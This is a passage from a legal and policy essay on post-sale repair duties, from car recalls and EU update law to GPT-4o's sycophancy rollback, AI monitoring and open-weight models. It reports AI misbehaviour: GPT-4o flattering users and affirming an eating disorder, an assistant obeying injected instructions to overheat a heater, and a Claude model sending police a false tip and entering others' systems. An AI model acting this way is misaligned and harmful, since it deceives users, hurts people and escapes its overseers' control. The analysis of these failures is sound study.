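The safest response would have been for Tesla to switch off Autosteer for two million people until it had a better way of keeping them attentive. But many owners like the feature, and switching it off would also have been the response most likely to bring complaints that Tesla had taken away something they had paid for. The recall instead relied on warnings and suspensions, and it left part of the remedy to the owner's choice, although the people who most need a stricter alert are probably among the least likely to choose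 one.

Software also cannot easily protect against everything an owner does. In Texas, a Model 3 crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Carmakers let drivers override such systems because a driver may need to accelerate out of danger.

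The difference depends more on who operates the car than on which company made it. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla began a commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. A petition soon alleged that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in school zones, and the agency is evaluating it, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). If the allegation is correct, Tesla cannot blame an inattentive owner.

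The developer of a hosted AI model can, like Waymo, withdraw a feature while it works on a repair, but users decide what to do with the model's answers, much as Tesla's owners decide whether to watch the road. If the model gives dangerous medical advice because of a training error, the developer can respond as Waymo did to the school bus problem. If people rely on the model for diagnoses despite the warnings, the developer faces the same problem as Tesla, and a notice that users can dismiss may change very little.

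## Samsung phones and the European rules on updates

US law requires carmakers to repair safety defects in cars they have already sold. Ten years ago, no European statute expressly required phone makers to do the same for software. When Google patched a security hole in Android, the operating system on most phones, each manufacturer decided which of its models would get the patch. Owners of the other models had phones that still worked but that criminals knew how to attack.

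The Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond began a campaign against this in July 2015. It focused on Samsung, which led the Dutch market for Android phones, according to Consumers International's *THE 'UPDATE!' CAMPAIGN*. In early 2016 Consumentenbond asked for a quick court order, but the judge thought the matter too complex for that procedure. It filed a fuller suit that November, asking the court to make Samsung supply each update within a month of its becoming available. Samsung would have had to do this for four years after a model's launch, two years after each sale, or both, according to Help Net Security's *Samsung doesn’t have to offer updates for phones older than two years* (2018). Consumentenbond also wanted Samsung to explain its update policy clearly to buyers.

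The District Court of The Hague ruled against Consumentenbond on 30 May 2018, for three reasons according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable. The association had not proved that there were real security risks and that Samsung was doing too little about them. Its demand for future updates was inadmissible because it did not allow enough for future developments. For instance, an old or cheap phone might lack the hardware for a later fix, as Android Police (2018) explained. The court also found that Samsung was by then informing buyers well enough, partly because of changes it had made during the lawsuit.

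Consumentenbond's lawyer complained that the association would have to prove a danger for every Samsung model in every situation, even though Google already rates the severity of each security hole. This criticism of the first reason is fair. The second reason is easier to defend, because a judge can hardly write a precise order about unknown faults in phones that do not exist yet. American judges refused to order recalls for a similar reason and left the matter to legislatures.

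A week after the ruling, a Dutch member of parliament asked the government whether it would act. In *Vragen van het lid Alkaya (SP)* (Alkaya and Keijzer, 2018), the government answered that poor digital security could make a phone defective under existing sales law, but that this would have to be judged case by case. It added that the EU was already negotiating a directive that would oblige sellers to supply security updates.

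### The seller's duty to supply updates

Two EU directives from 2019 have applied since January 2022. The sales directive (2019/771) covers goods, including those that need software to work, such as phones. The digital content directive (2019/770) covers digital content and services, which would include a chatbot subscription, and also many services that businesses provide in exchange for personal data instead of money. Under both, the business that sells to the consumer must make sure that the consumer hears about and receives the updates, including security updates, that keep the product up to the legal standard.

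For a one-off purchase, this duty lasts as long as the consumer may reasonably expect, given the type and purpose of the product and the circumstances of the sale. The directives' recitals, introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, suggest that this is normally at least as long as the seller is liable for defects, which is two years for a phone. They suggest it is sometimes longer for security updates. For a subscription, the duty lasts as long as the contract. The seller does not have to supply new versions with more features. It can sell a product without updates only if it specifically tells the buyer and the buyer expressly agrees, so a line in the general terms is not enough.

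If a consumer does not install an update within a reasonable time, the seller is not liable for a fault that results solely from the missing update. This exception applies only if someone told the consumer about the update and the consequences of not installing it, and if poor instructions did not cause the failure to install it. The exception could affect many people, since research by the Dutch economics ministry found that more than half of Dutch people do not update their smart devices, because they lack the time or find it a hassle, according to Privacy-Web.

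The main weakness of these rules is that they put the duty on the seller instead of the manufacturer, as German law also does (reuschlaw, 2022). A shop that sells Samsung phones cannot write a patch for them, and it may not even know how long Samsung will supply patches. Large online shops told the Dutch consumer regulator, ACM, that manufacturers did not always give them this information (*Better information about updates when purchasing a smart device*). The shop can try to recover its costs from whichever company in the supply chain was responsible, but that does not fix the security flaw. The same problem arises for a shop that sells a talking toy containing another company's AI model, but not for an AI developer that sells subscriptions directly to consumers, because that developer is both seller and maker.

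Since June 2025, EU ecodesign rules have required phone makers to keep operating system updates free and available for at least five years after they stop selling a model. However, the wording applies to makers that provide updates, so a maker could argue that it does not have to produce any. Competition has pushed some companies beyond what the law requires. Samsung has promised seven years of updates for its most expensive phones since 2024, which is longer than Consumentenbond had asked for.

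### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation from 2024, places the duty on manufacturers. It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to apps. Cars, aircraft and medical devices have separate rules. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027.

Before selling a product, the manufacturer must set a support period, during which it has to keep supplying fixes. The period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product and what they reasonably expect. It must be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends.

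During the support period, the manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities without delay and supply security updates free of charge, unless it agrees otherwise with a business that orders a tailor-made product. Where technically feasible, it must keep security fixes separate from new features, so that users can install the fixes without the features. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later.

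The Act also deals with people who never install updates. Where appropriate for the product, security updates must install automatically unless the user opts out, and the user must be able to postpone them. Automatic installation should help far more people than a notice would, judging by how many cars received Tesla's Autopilot update.

One part of the Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report serious security problems, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product or that a severe incident has affected its security, and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, and within one month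 for a severe incident, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The reporting duty covers products that were on the market before the Act, but the duty to supply fixes generally does not.

From December 2027, consumer associations will be able to sue manufacturers over breaches of the Act that harm consumers collectively. Consumentenbond could then bring a case similar to the one it lost. It would still have to show that the manufacturer had left a vulnerability unfixed, but it would no longer have to persuade a judge to establish the duty, because the Act already imposes it.

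AI software falls under the Act if it is a product or part of one. A model that runs on a phone or comes as a computer program is covered, and so is an app that gets its answers from a hosted model. The app maker's own servers count as part of the product if the app cannot work without them. But a chatbot available only through a web browser is generally a stand-alone service and falls outside the Act. A developer might therefore have a duty under the Act to fix its phone app but not its website, though in practice both would probably use the same corrected model.

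A more serious limit is that the Act covers only cybersecurity. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. If an AI assistant obeys instructions hidden in an email and forwards its owner's passwords to a stranger, that is very likely a vulnerability. If it recommends a dangerous dose of medicine in answer to an honest question, nobody has attacked anything, so the Act requires neither a fix nor a report. (Some faults of this kind fall under the EU's AI Act.)

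### Liability for defective software

People injured by a defective product need compensation as well as a patch. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853, governs that compensation and replaces a directive from 1985. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old directive covered only products from before that day, so neither would have covered products launched on the day itself. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the wording in May.

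An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice under the chat window that AI makes mistakes would not be a sufficient defence. A manufacturer also cannot use contract terms like Crock-Pot's to exclude or cap its liability to the victim.

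Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the user's device or on the developer's servers, and an AI developer is a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is also liable as a manufacturer. If the defect is in a model that the company bought from a developer, the victim can claim full compensation from either one.

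Information, however, is not a product, and chatbot developers may try to use this as a defence. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who was hurt after following an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that the same reasoning covers a chatbot's medical advice. But a newspaper only carries what somebody wrote, whereas the chatbot's software produces the wrong answer itself, and under the directive's recitals a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected harmful behaviour. A person harmed by a chatbot's advice therefore seems to have the better argument, though no court has yet ruled on the question under the new directive.

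#### The manufacturer's control

Under the 1985 directive a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. The new directive keeps this defence, but Article 11(2) removes it if the defect is due to any of the following and the matter is within the manufacturer's control:

- a digital service that the product needs in order to perform one of its functions
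- software, including updates and upgrades
- a lack of updates that are necessary to maintain safety
- a substantial modification of the product.

The European definition of control is broad. A manufacturer has control over the updates and components that it supplies or allows someone else to supply. It also has control if it "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", even if it has never sent one. An internet connection and a working update system would therefore be enough to remove the defence. In the American press case, by contrast, Cincinnati's mailings and service calls did not give it enough control to create a duty to repair.

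But the directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, as recital 51 states. It only makes manufacturers pay for injuries that a missing update causes. If a fix costs €2 million and the company expects to pay €500,000 in claims without it, the directive alone gives the company no financial reason to write the fix. The Cyber Resilience Act would require the fix only if the fault were a security vulnerability. For a dangerous fault that no attacker can exploit, the consumer may have to rely on the seller's duty or on other safety laws.

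The directive partly addresses the Michigan judges' fear that a duty to repair would punish progress, because releasing a better version does not in itself make the old one defective. A victim must normally sue within ten years of the product's arrival on the market, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new period, but an ordinary update does not. Unless other safety rules set a different test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates a hazard or changes the nature or level of an existing one. An AI system that keeps learning after sale can modify itself in this way. The rule resembles Smith's proposal to treat an update as a new sale, but applies only to major changes.

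#### Proof, damage and open-source software

Proving a defect in an AI model could be very hard for someone with no access to the developer's records. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product is defective if the developer refuses, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore help the victim win compensation. If the case is still too complex to prove, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The victim does not need to explain how the model works. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

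Victims can claim compensation for death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they use it only for work, and for the loss of data that they do not use professionally. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the old €500 threshold for property damage disappears. The directive does not cover the defective product itself, breaches of privacy, discrimination or purely financial losses. If an AI agent books the wrong flight or sends money to a fraudster, the customer will need another legal basis for a claim.

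Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A student who retrains a model as a hobby and publishes it is not liable, but a company that builds the student's model into a toy is liable for the toy, including the model. Supplying software in return for personal data counts as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The exemption may well not protect a developer that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services.

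### Transposition by the member states

The Product Liability Directive does not apply directly, so each EU country has to pass its own law by 9 December 2026. Many will miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no visible progress. Germany passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). The Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December.

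If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. The courts would apply the old national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim might have a claim against the state for the delay.

The national laws will also differ somewhat. The directive lets a manufacturer avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but it allows countries to remove this defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) notes that Germany is keeping the defence while Finland's draft leaves it out. According to Reed Smith, the Finnish and Swedish drafts may also make it easier for victims to rely on the presumptions in complex cases. In October, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies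 clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive separate liability rules for AI.

### An assistant that becomes unsafe after three years

Maria buys a home assistant from a shop in 2028 for €200. It is a speaker with an AI model inside that reads out her messages and controls her appliances. The manufacturer can update it over the internet. In 2031 criminals discover that an instruction hidden in a message can make the assistant turn an electric heater to full power. The trick becomes widely known, but the manufacturer offers no update. Some months later the assistant receives such a message while Maria is asleep, and the resulting fire burns her hand and destroys her sofa.

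The company cannot defend itself by saying that the assistant was safe in 2028, because the missing update was within its control. It also cannot argue that nobody knew of the trick at the time of sale, because the relevant period includes the years in which it kept control. The criminals' part in the fire does not reduce its liability. Maria can recover her medical costs, lost income and the value of the sofa, plus compensation for pain if national law allows it. If the criminals had emptied her bank account instead, she would probably recover nothing from the company under the directive.

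The company has also broken the Cyber Resilience Act, because support for the assistant should last until at least 2033 unless people were expected to use it for a shorter time. Regulators can fine the company and order it to correct the breach. If a court agrees that a buyer can reasonably expect security updates for three years, Maria can demand an update from the shop or, failing that, some or all of her €200 back.

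Suppose instead that the company sends out a fix within a week, with a clear warning about the risk of fire. Maria has switched off automatic updates and dismisses the warning, and the fire happens six months later. The shop is no longer liable. The company has met its duty under the Act, provided that the fix works and that automatic updates were on by default. Under recital 51, the company is also not liable for the missing update, because Maria's decision not to install it was outside the company's control. Even if a court found the assistant defective, it could reduce or refuse her compensation because of her negligence.

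The result is less clear if the fire injures a guest, who had no chance to install the update. Under the directive, another person's failure to act does not normally reduce a manufacturer's liability, which favours the guest. But recital 51 makes no exception for injured people who do not own the product. If the courts follow it strictly, the guest will have to sue Maria, who may have no insurance or money.

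If support ends in 2033 and someone finds a new trick in 2035, the Act no longer requires the company to fix it. But the company remains in control because it can still send updates, and a victim can claim until 2038. The company might reply that nobody is entitled to expect a safe assistant two years after the published end of support. It could also give up control by shutting down its update system in 2033, which might protect it from some claims but would leave owners with no prospect of a fix.

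If the model ran on the company's own servers, Maria would not have to install anything, and the company could not blame her if it failed to make a fix.

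## GPT-4o: correcting a model that the developer hosts

In April 2025 OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and removed it within days. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and none of them had to install anything to get the fix. The faulty update had reached them just as easily, because a developer that hosts its model can change it for everyone at once.

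### The update of April 2025

OpenAI explained the episode twice, briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits Bloomberg with a test in which a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

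The cause was how OpenAI had trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made changes to memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked good on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

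An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.58. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65. The flattering answer moves ahead once the main signal's weight drops below about 57%, although nobody has decided to reward flattery.

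The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. It did well on most of the standard test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. No test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and its published guidelines discouraged it. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test results over the experts' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

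The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn good ratings. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well on such a test because it flattered them.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Over the weekend its staff reviewed early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday they were sure something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

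OpenAI completed the rollback about five days after the first release. Waymo took eight weeks from its first known school bus violation, and Abbott's firmware had reached only a quarter of the active heart devices after more than a year. But OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand, and its release notes contained little detail, so users who noticed the change had no official explanation. The company promised to announce even subtle updates, test for sycophancy and treat bad behaviour as a reason to stop a release.

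*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* calls OpenAI's first explanation "paper thin". It also says that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some people's delusions before the update, and that the update made the problem much worse. If that is right, the rollback restored a milder form of the same fault.

### Six kinds of correction

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had urged developers to prepare for such moments. It lists ways to limit a hosted model after release. A developer can block particular users, cap the number of requests, remove features, forbid high-stakes uses or shut the model down. The list has no separate entry for system instructions or rollback, the two corrections OpenAI used, probably because the researchers were thinking of catastrophic misuse and not of a model that flatters people. With those two added,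 a developer has roughly six options. The speeds below are rough estimates, except for the GPT-4o rollback.

| Correction | Speed | Main side effect | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions: change the standing text the model receives | Minutes to hours | The model may ignore the new text or overdo it | Repeat the conversations that went wrong, including long ones |
| Filter: block dangerous requests or answers with a separate program | Hours if the filter exists, weeks if not | Some harmless requests fail | Count missed cases and false alarms on examples that people have labelled |
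| Further training: change the model's parameters | Days to weeks | Unrelated behaviour may change | Rerun every earlier test as well as those for the fault |
| Rollback: return to an earlier version | About a day for GPT-4o | Users lose improvements, and old faults return | Test the earlier version for the same fault |
| Restriction: limit who may use the model, how much or for what | Minutes to hours | Legitimate users lose something they need | Look for people who get round the limit, for example with new accounts |
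| Withdrawal: stop offering the model | Minutes in an emergency, months with notice | Customers' applications stop working | Confirm that nothing still calls the model, and see what people use instead |

OpenAI sensibly combined a quick patch with a slower repair. New instructions can take effect almost immediately, but they don't change a model's parameters, and the model may return to its earlier behavior in a long conversation.

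Further training changes a model more deeply, and its effects are harder to contain. In 2025, researchers led by Jan Betley trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes. The model then also gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code. The study tested harmful training rather than a repair, but its result suggests that narrow training can have wide effects. A more ordinary risk is that a model trained to stop recommending dangerous doses of a painkiller also stops answering a nurse's routine question about the drug. The April update itself consisted of changes that OpenAI had regarded as improvements.

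Rollback avoids this uncertainty because the developer already knows how the earlier version behaves. But it works only if the earlier version doesn't have the fault. If every version of a model has given the same wrong dose, rolling back won't correct it.

Shutting a model down becomes harder as more people depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down after 16 hours because of its toxic posts, and Galactica, a model that Meta withdrew after three days because of its false statements. Hardly anyone had built anything on either model. Where a hospital or power company relies on a model, the report recommends arranging a fallback beforehand, such as a less capable system or human staff. It also recommends contracts that allow the developer to make corrections, so that a customer cannot object when a correction is most needed.

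### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). When OpenAI (2026) announced a second removal for 13 February 2026, it acknowledged that some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work and that some had preferred the model's warmth. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on any given day, though that probably still meant hundreds of thousands of people. Business customers could use it in customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users* reports that the company had used the protesters' feedback to improve the personality of the model's successors.

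The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that people were still campaigning for the model eight months after OpenAI retired it. One campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the trained parameters, without the training data or methods, so that the company would not have to keep running the model. He complained that OpenAI considered GPT-4o outdated enough to retire but valuable enough to withhold forever. His proposal would give users what they want, but OpenAI could never correct the copies they downloaded.

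According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, one critic argued that the campaign was itself evidence of the fault, since GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its removal. This may be true of some users, but people also protest when they lose a product that works well for them. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that in November 2026 users objected in much the same way to that model's retirement and called its replacement inferior. Attachment alone is therefore poor evidence that a model is sycophantic.

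When a developer ends support for a hosted model, the product stops working too. A phone, by contrast, keeps working after its support period, with security holes that nobody will fix, and a farm machine may stay dangerous for decades. A developer that has switched off every hosted copy of a model no longer has to worry about new injuries from it, but customers need enough time to move to another model. OpenAI has recently given about six months' notice to businesses that use its models through a programming interface. On 1 October 2026, for example, it announced that GPT-5.1 would become unavailable through that interface on 1 April 2027. Versions that customers have trained further end on the same day as the model they are based on, so a business can also lose its own work. The title of a thread on OpenAI's community forum gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o, eleven months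 after it left ChatGPT.

### How developers monitor use

The flattery was easy to notice because it affected ordinary conversations everywhere. Developers often look for rarer faults with a classifier, a program that scores each request or answer for signs of a particular problem. It can run live and block an answer, or scan the logs later.

When a classifier looks for something rare, most of what it flags can be false alarms. Suppose users have 10 million conversations a day, and 1,000 of them contain dangerous medical advice. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 950 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. The developer can pass the flagged conversations to a slower, more capable model. If this second check keeps 90% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones, staff receive about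 855 dangerous conversations and 1,000 harmless ones. Staff can manage that number, but the two checks together have missed 145 dangerous conversations.

A classifier also checks only for problems that somebody has thought of. Staff can find others by reading a random sample of conversations, but a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of missing a fault that appears in one conversation in 10,000.

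A third method produces summaries that reveal less about individuals. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described one such tool, Clio, in 2024. A model summarises each conversation without names or other private details, the software groups similar summaries, and staff see only groups large enough to hide any one person. Staff could learn from this that many people have begun asking about painkillers. They will tend to miss a fault that affects three people, because the tool hides small groups to protect privacy.

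All of these methods require logs. If a business customer forbids the developer to keep its data, the developer can still run a live classifier on the text before discarding it, provided the contract allows this. Otherwise the developer depends on the customer to monitor its own use and report faults, much as a carmaker depends on dealers. O'Brien and colleagues see a need for such cooperation even where logs exist, because people who know the application can better judge which alerts matter.

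### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said that more users had begun to seek deeply personal advice from ChatGPT. A duty to monitor could require companies to search these conversations, and perhaps to keep them longer than they otherwise would. Stored conversations can also be used for other purposes. In 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by newspapers. People who expect someone to read their chats may also stop asking the questions they most need answered.

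Having software do nearly all the reading helps protect privacy, but staff in the example above would still read 1,000 harmless conversations a day, and those that look like medical emergencies would be among the most private. Clio-like summaries are less intrusive but miss rare faults. A developer can also rely on users who choose to report bad conversations, but few people report a model for praising them.

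A developer can find many faults without any user's data by testing the model with conversations its own staff write. Sycophancy was such a fault, and OpenAI's testers had sensed something was wrong before any ordinary user was affected. In that case, a duty to test thoroughly would have done more good than a duty to read more users' chats. But staff cannot easily imitate a lonely person who talks every night for six months to a chatbot that remembers everything, and some of the worst harm may come from conversations like that.

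On balance, the objection justifies strict limits on who reads conversations and how long the developer keeps them. It is a much weaker argument against automated checks for a few grave dangers, especially if the developer tells users about the checks and deletes the conversations that the checks do not flag.

### Ten weeks before anyone noticed

A developer that keeps logs may still be slow to find a fault. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that it should not have taken. The cases arose in the company's own tests and internal work, not in customer use, and Anthropic judged that they had minimal effect on the outside world.

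In one case, on 18 July, Anthropic had a model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and the model used a public form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip because the website had marked it as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

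Anthropic was searching its records during those ten weeks. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems during security tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a relevant set of records. Staff came across those records in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

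Anthropic published those results on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the false tip. The scan was designed to find break-ins, and filling in a public form is not a break-in. OpenAI recognised the fault in GPT-4o within a weekend because millions of people were seeing it. The false tip, by contrast, left one record among hundreds of millions, and neither a user nor the police had complained.

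Live monitoring can shorten the delay for dangers a developer has foreseen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for internal tests that blocks certain actions before they take effect and alerts a person. After the October findings, Anthropic switched off internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

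Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the reporting period starts when the manufacturer learns of the problem. If legislators had written a similar rule for AI incidents, it would have covered the nine days between Anthropic's discovery and its message to the police, but not the 72 days before the discovery. The American duty to warn is stricter in this respect, because it also applies to risks that a seller should have known about. A court would have to decide how closely a developer should read its own logs, and there is no settled standard for that.

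### Remedy after a rollback

A rollback protects people who use the model afterwards, but it doesn't help someone whom ChatGPT encouraged, on the last weekend of April 2025, to send an angry resignation letter or stop taking a medicine. When a carmaker repairs a faulty brake, the danger to the owner is gone, whereas a user may still be acting on a chatbot's bad answer months after the developer has corrected the model.

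The last stage of O'Brien and colleagues' process includes notifying customers and "providing remedy" to them. In its two accounts, OpenAI neither offers a refund or compensation nor mentions contacting individual users about the advice they had received. A refund would have been small, since five days of a $20 monthly subscription cost a little over $3, and most people used ChatGPT for free.

A warning might have been more useful. OpenAI knew when it had released and removed the update, so it could have placed a notice beside every conversation from those days, telling the user that the model had been too agreeable and that any important advice needed a second look. This would have cost little, and nobody would have had to read the conversations. For a more serious fault, such as a wrong dose, the developer could search its logs for people who had received the error and write to them directly.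 Deleting conversations quickly to protect privacy removes this way of reaching the people who need the warning.

To get compensation, however, a person who has suffered a serious loss has to rely on the terms of service or go to court.

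## Open-weight models: copies the developer cannot reach

In August 2025, about three months after rolling back GPT-4o, OpenAI published the weights (trained parameters) of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could retrain the models to stop refusing harmful requests, and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or revoke access.

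*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, Transactions on Machine Learning Research) contrasts the release of gpt-oss-120b with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI could take back the update, but not gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Before release, a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, test how harmful a hostile user could make the model by retraining it, and open access in stages. Afterwards, it can study where copies have spread, but it cannot watch conversations, block users or make anyone install a fix. It can publish a filter alongside the model, but users can switch it off.

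### From one download to thousands of versions

OpenAI publishes gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model, on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that the site counts every request for a model's files as a download. A test program that fetches the model every night adds about 30 downloads a month, while a company that fetches it once and runs it on a thousand machines adds one. OpenAI still controls its own page, but the download count doesn't show who has the files.

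Copies also spread through other sites. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b* page has instructions for getting the model through Ollama and LM Studio, two programs for running models on a personal computer. At least one other company hosts a copy of that page. OpenAI can ask such sites to remove or update a model, but it cannot technically do so itself.

The next step is usually compression, which stores each parameter with fewer bits so the model needs less memory. By December 2025, Hugging Face listed 141 compressed versions of gpt-oss-20b. One of them, Unsloth's *gpt-oss-20b-GGUF*, had 199,536 downloads in a month. Dell's customer portal also lists Unsloth's version, so a Dell customer may run OpenAI's model without ever dealing with OpenAI. OpenAI can download and test these public versions, but only their makers can correct them.

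Some users fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. An ordinary gaming computer may be enough to do this with gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI never sees a fine-tuned version that stays on the user's computer, and may not recognise one that the user publishes. More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent model, according to research cited in *modelDNA* (2026).

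Others merge models by averaging their parameters. If a parameter is 0.20 in one model and 0.60 in another, a merged model that takes 70% from the first and 30% from the second has 0.32. *modelDNA* describes a tool that estimates these shares from samples of the parameters. Such tools can identify a model's ancestors even when nobody has recorded them, but they need access to the files.

The number of derivatives is uncertain even for the most popular models. In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models (王, *Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell*, 2026). Alibaba put the figure above 300,000 (Fortune, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, 2026), possibly because it included other platforms. By December Hugging Face's count had passed 170,000 (凤凰网, *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月*,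 2026). Many of these models are derivatives of other derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that 7% of all model downloads go to versions at least two steps from the original.

Large models are easier to reach because few people can run them at home. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the processors for one large Llama model from Meta cost at least $200,000. Most users of such a model rent access from a hosting firm. The developer can't see their conversations, but it can contact the firm, and if the firm installs a corrected version, all its customers get it.

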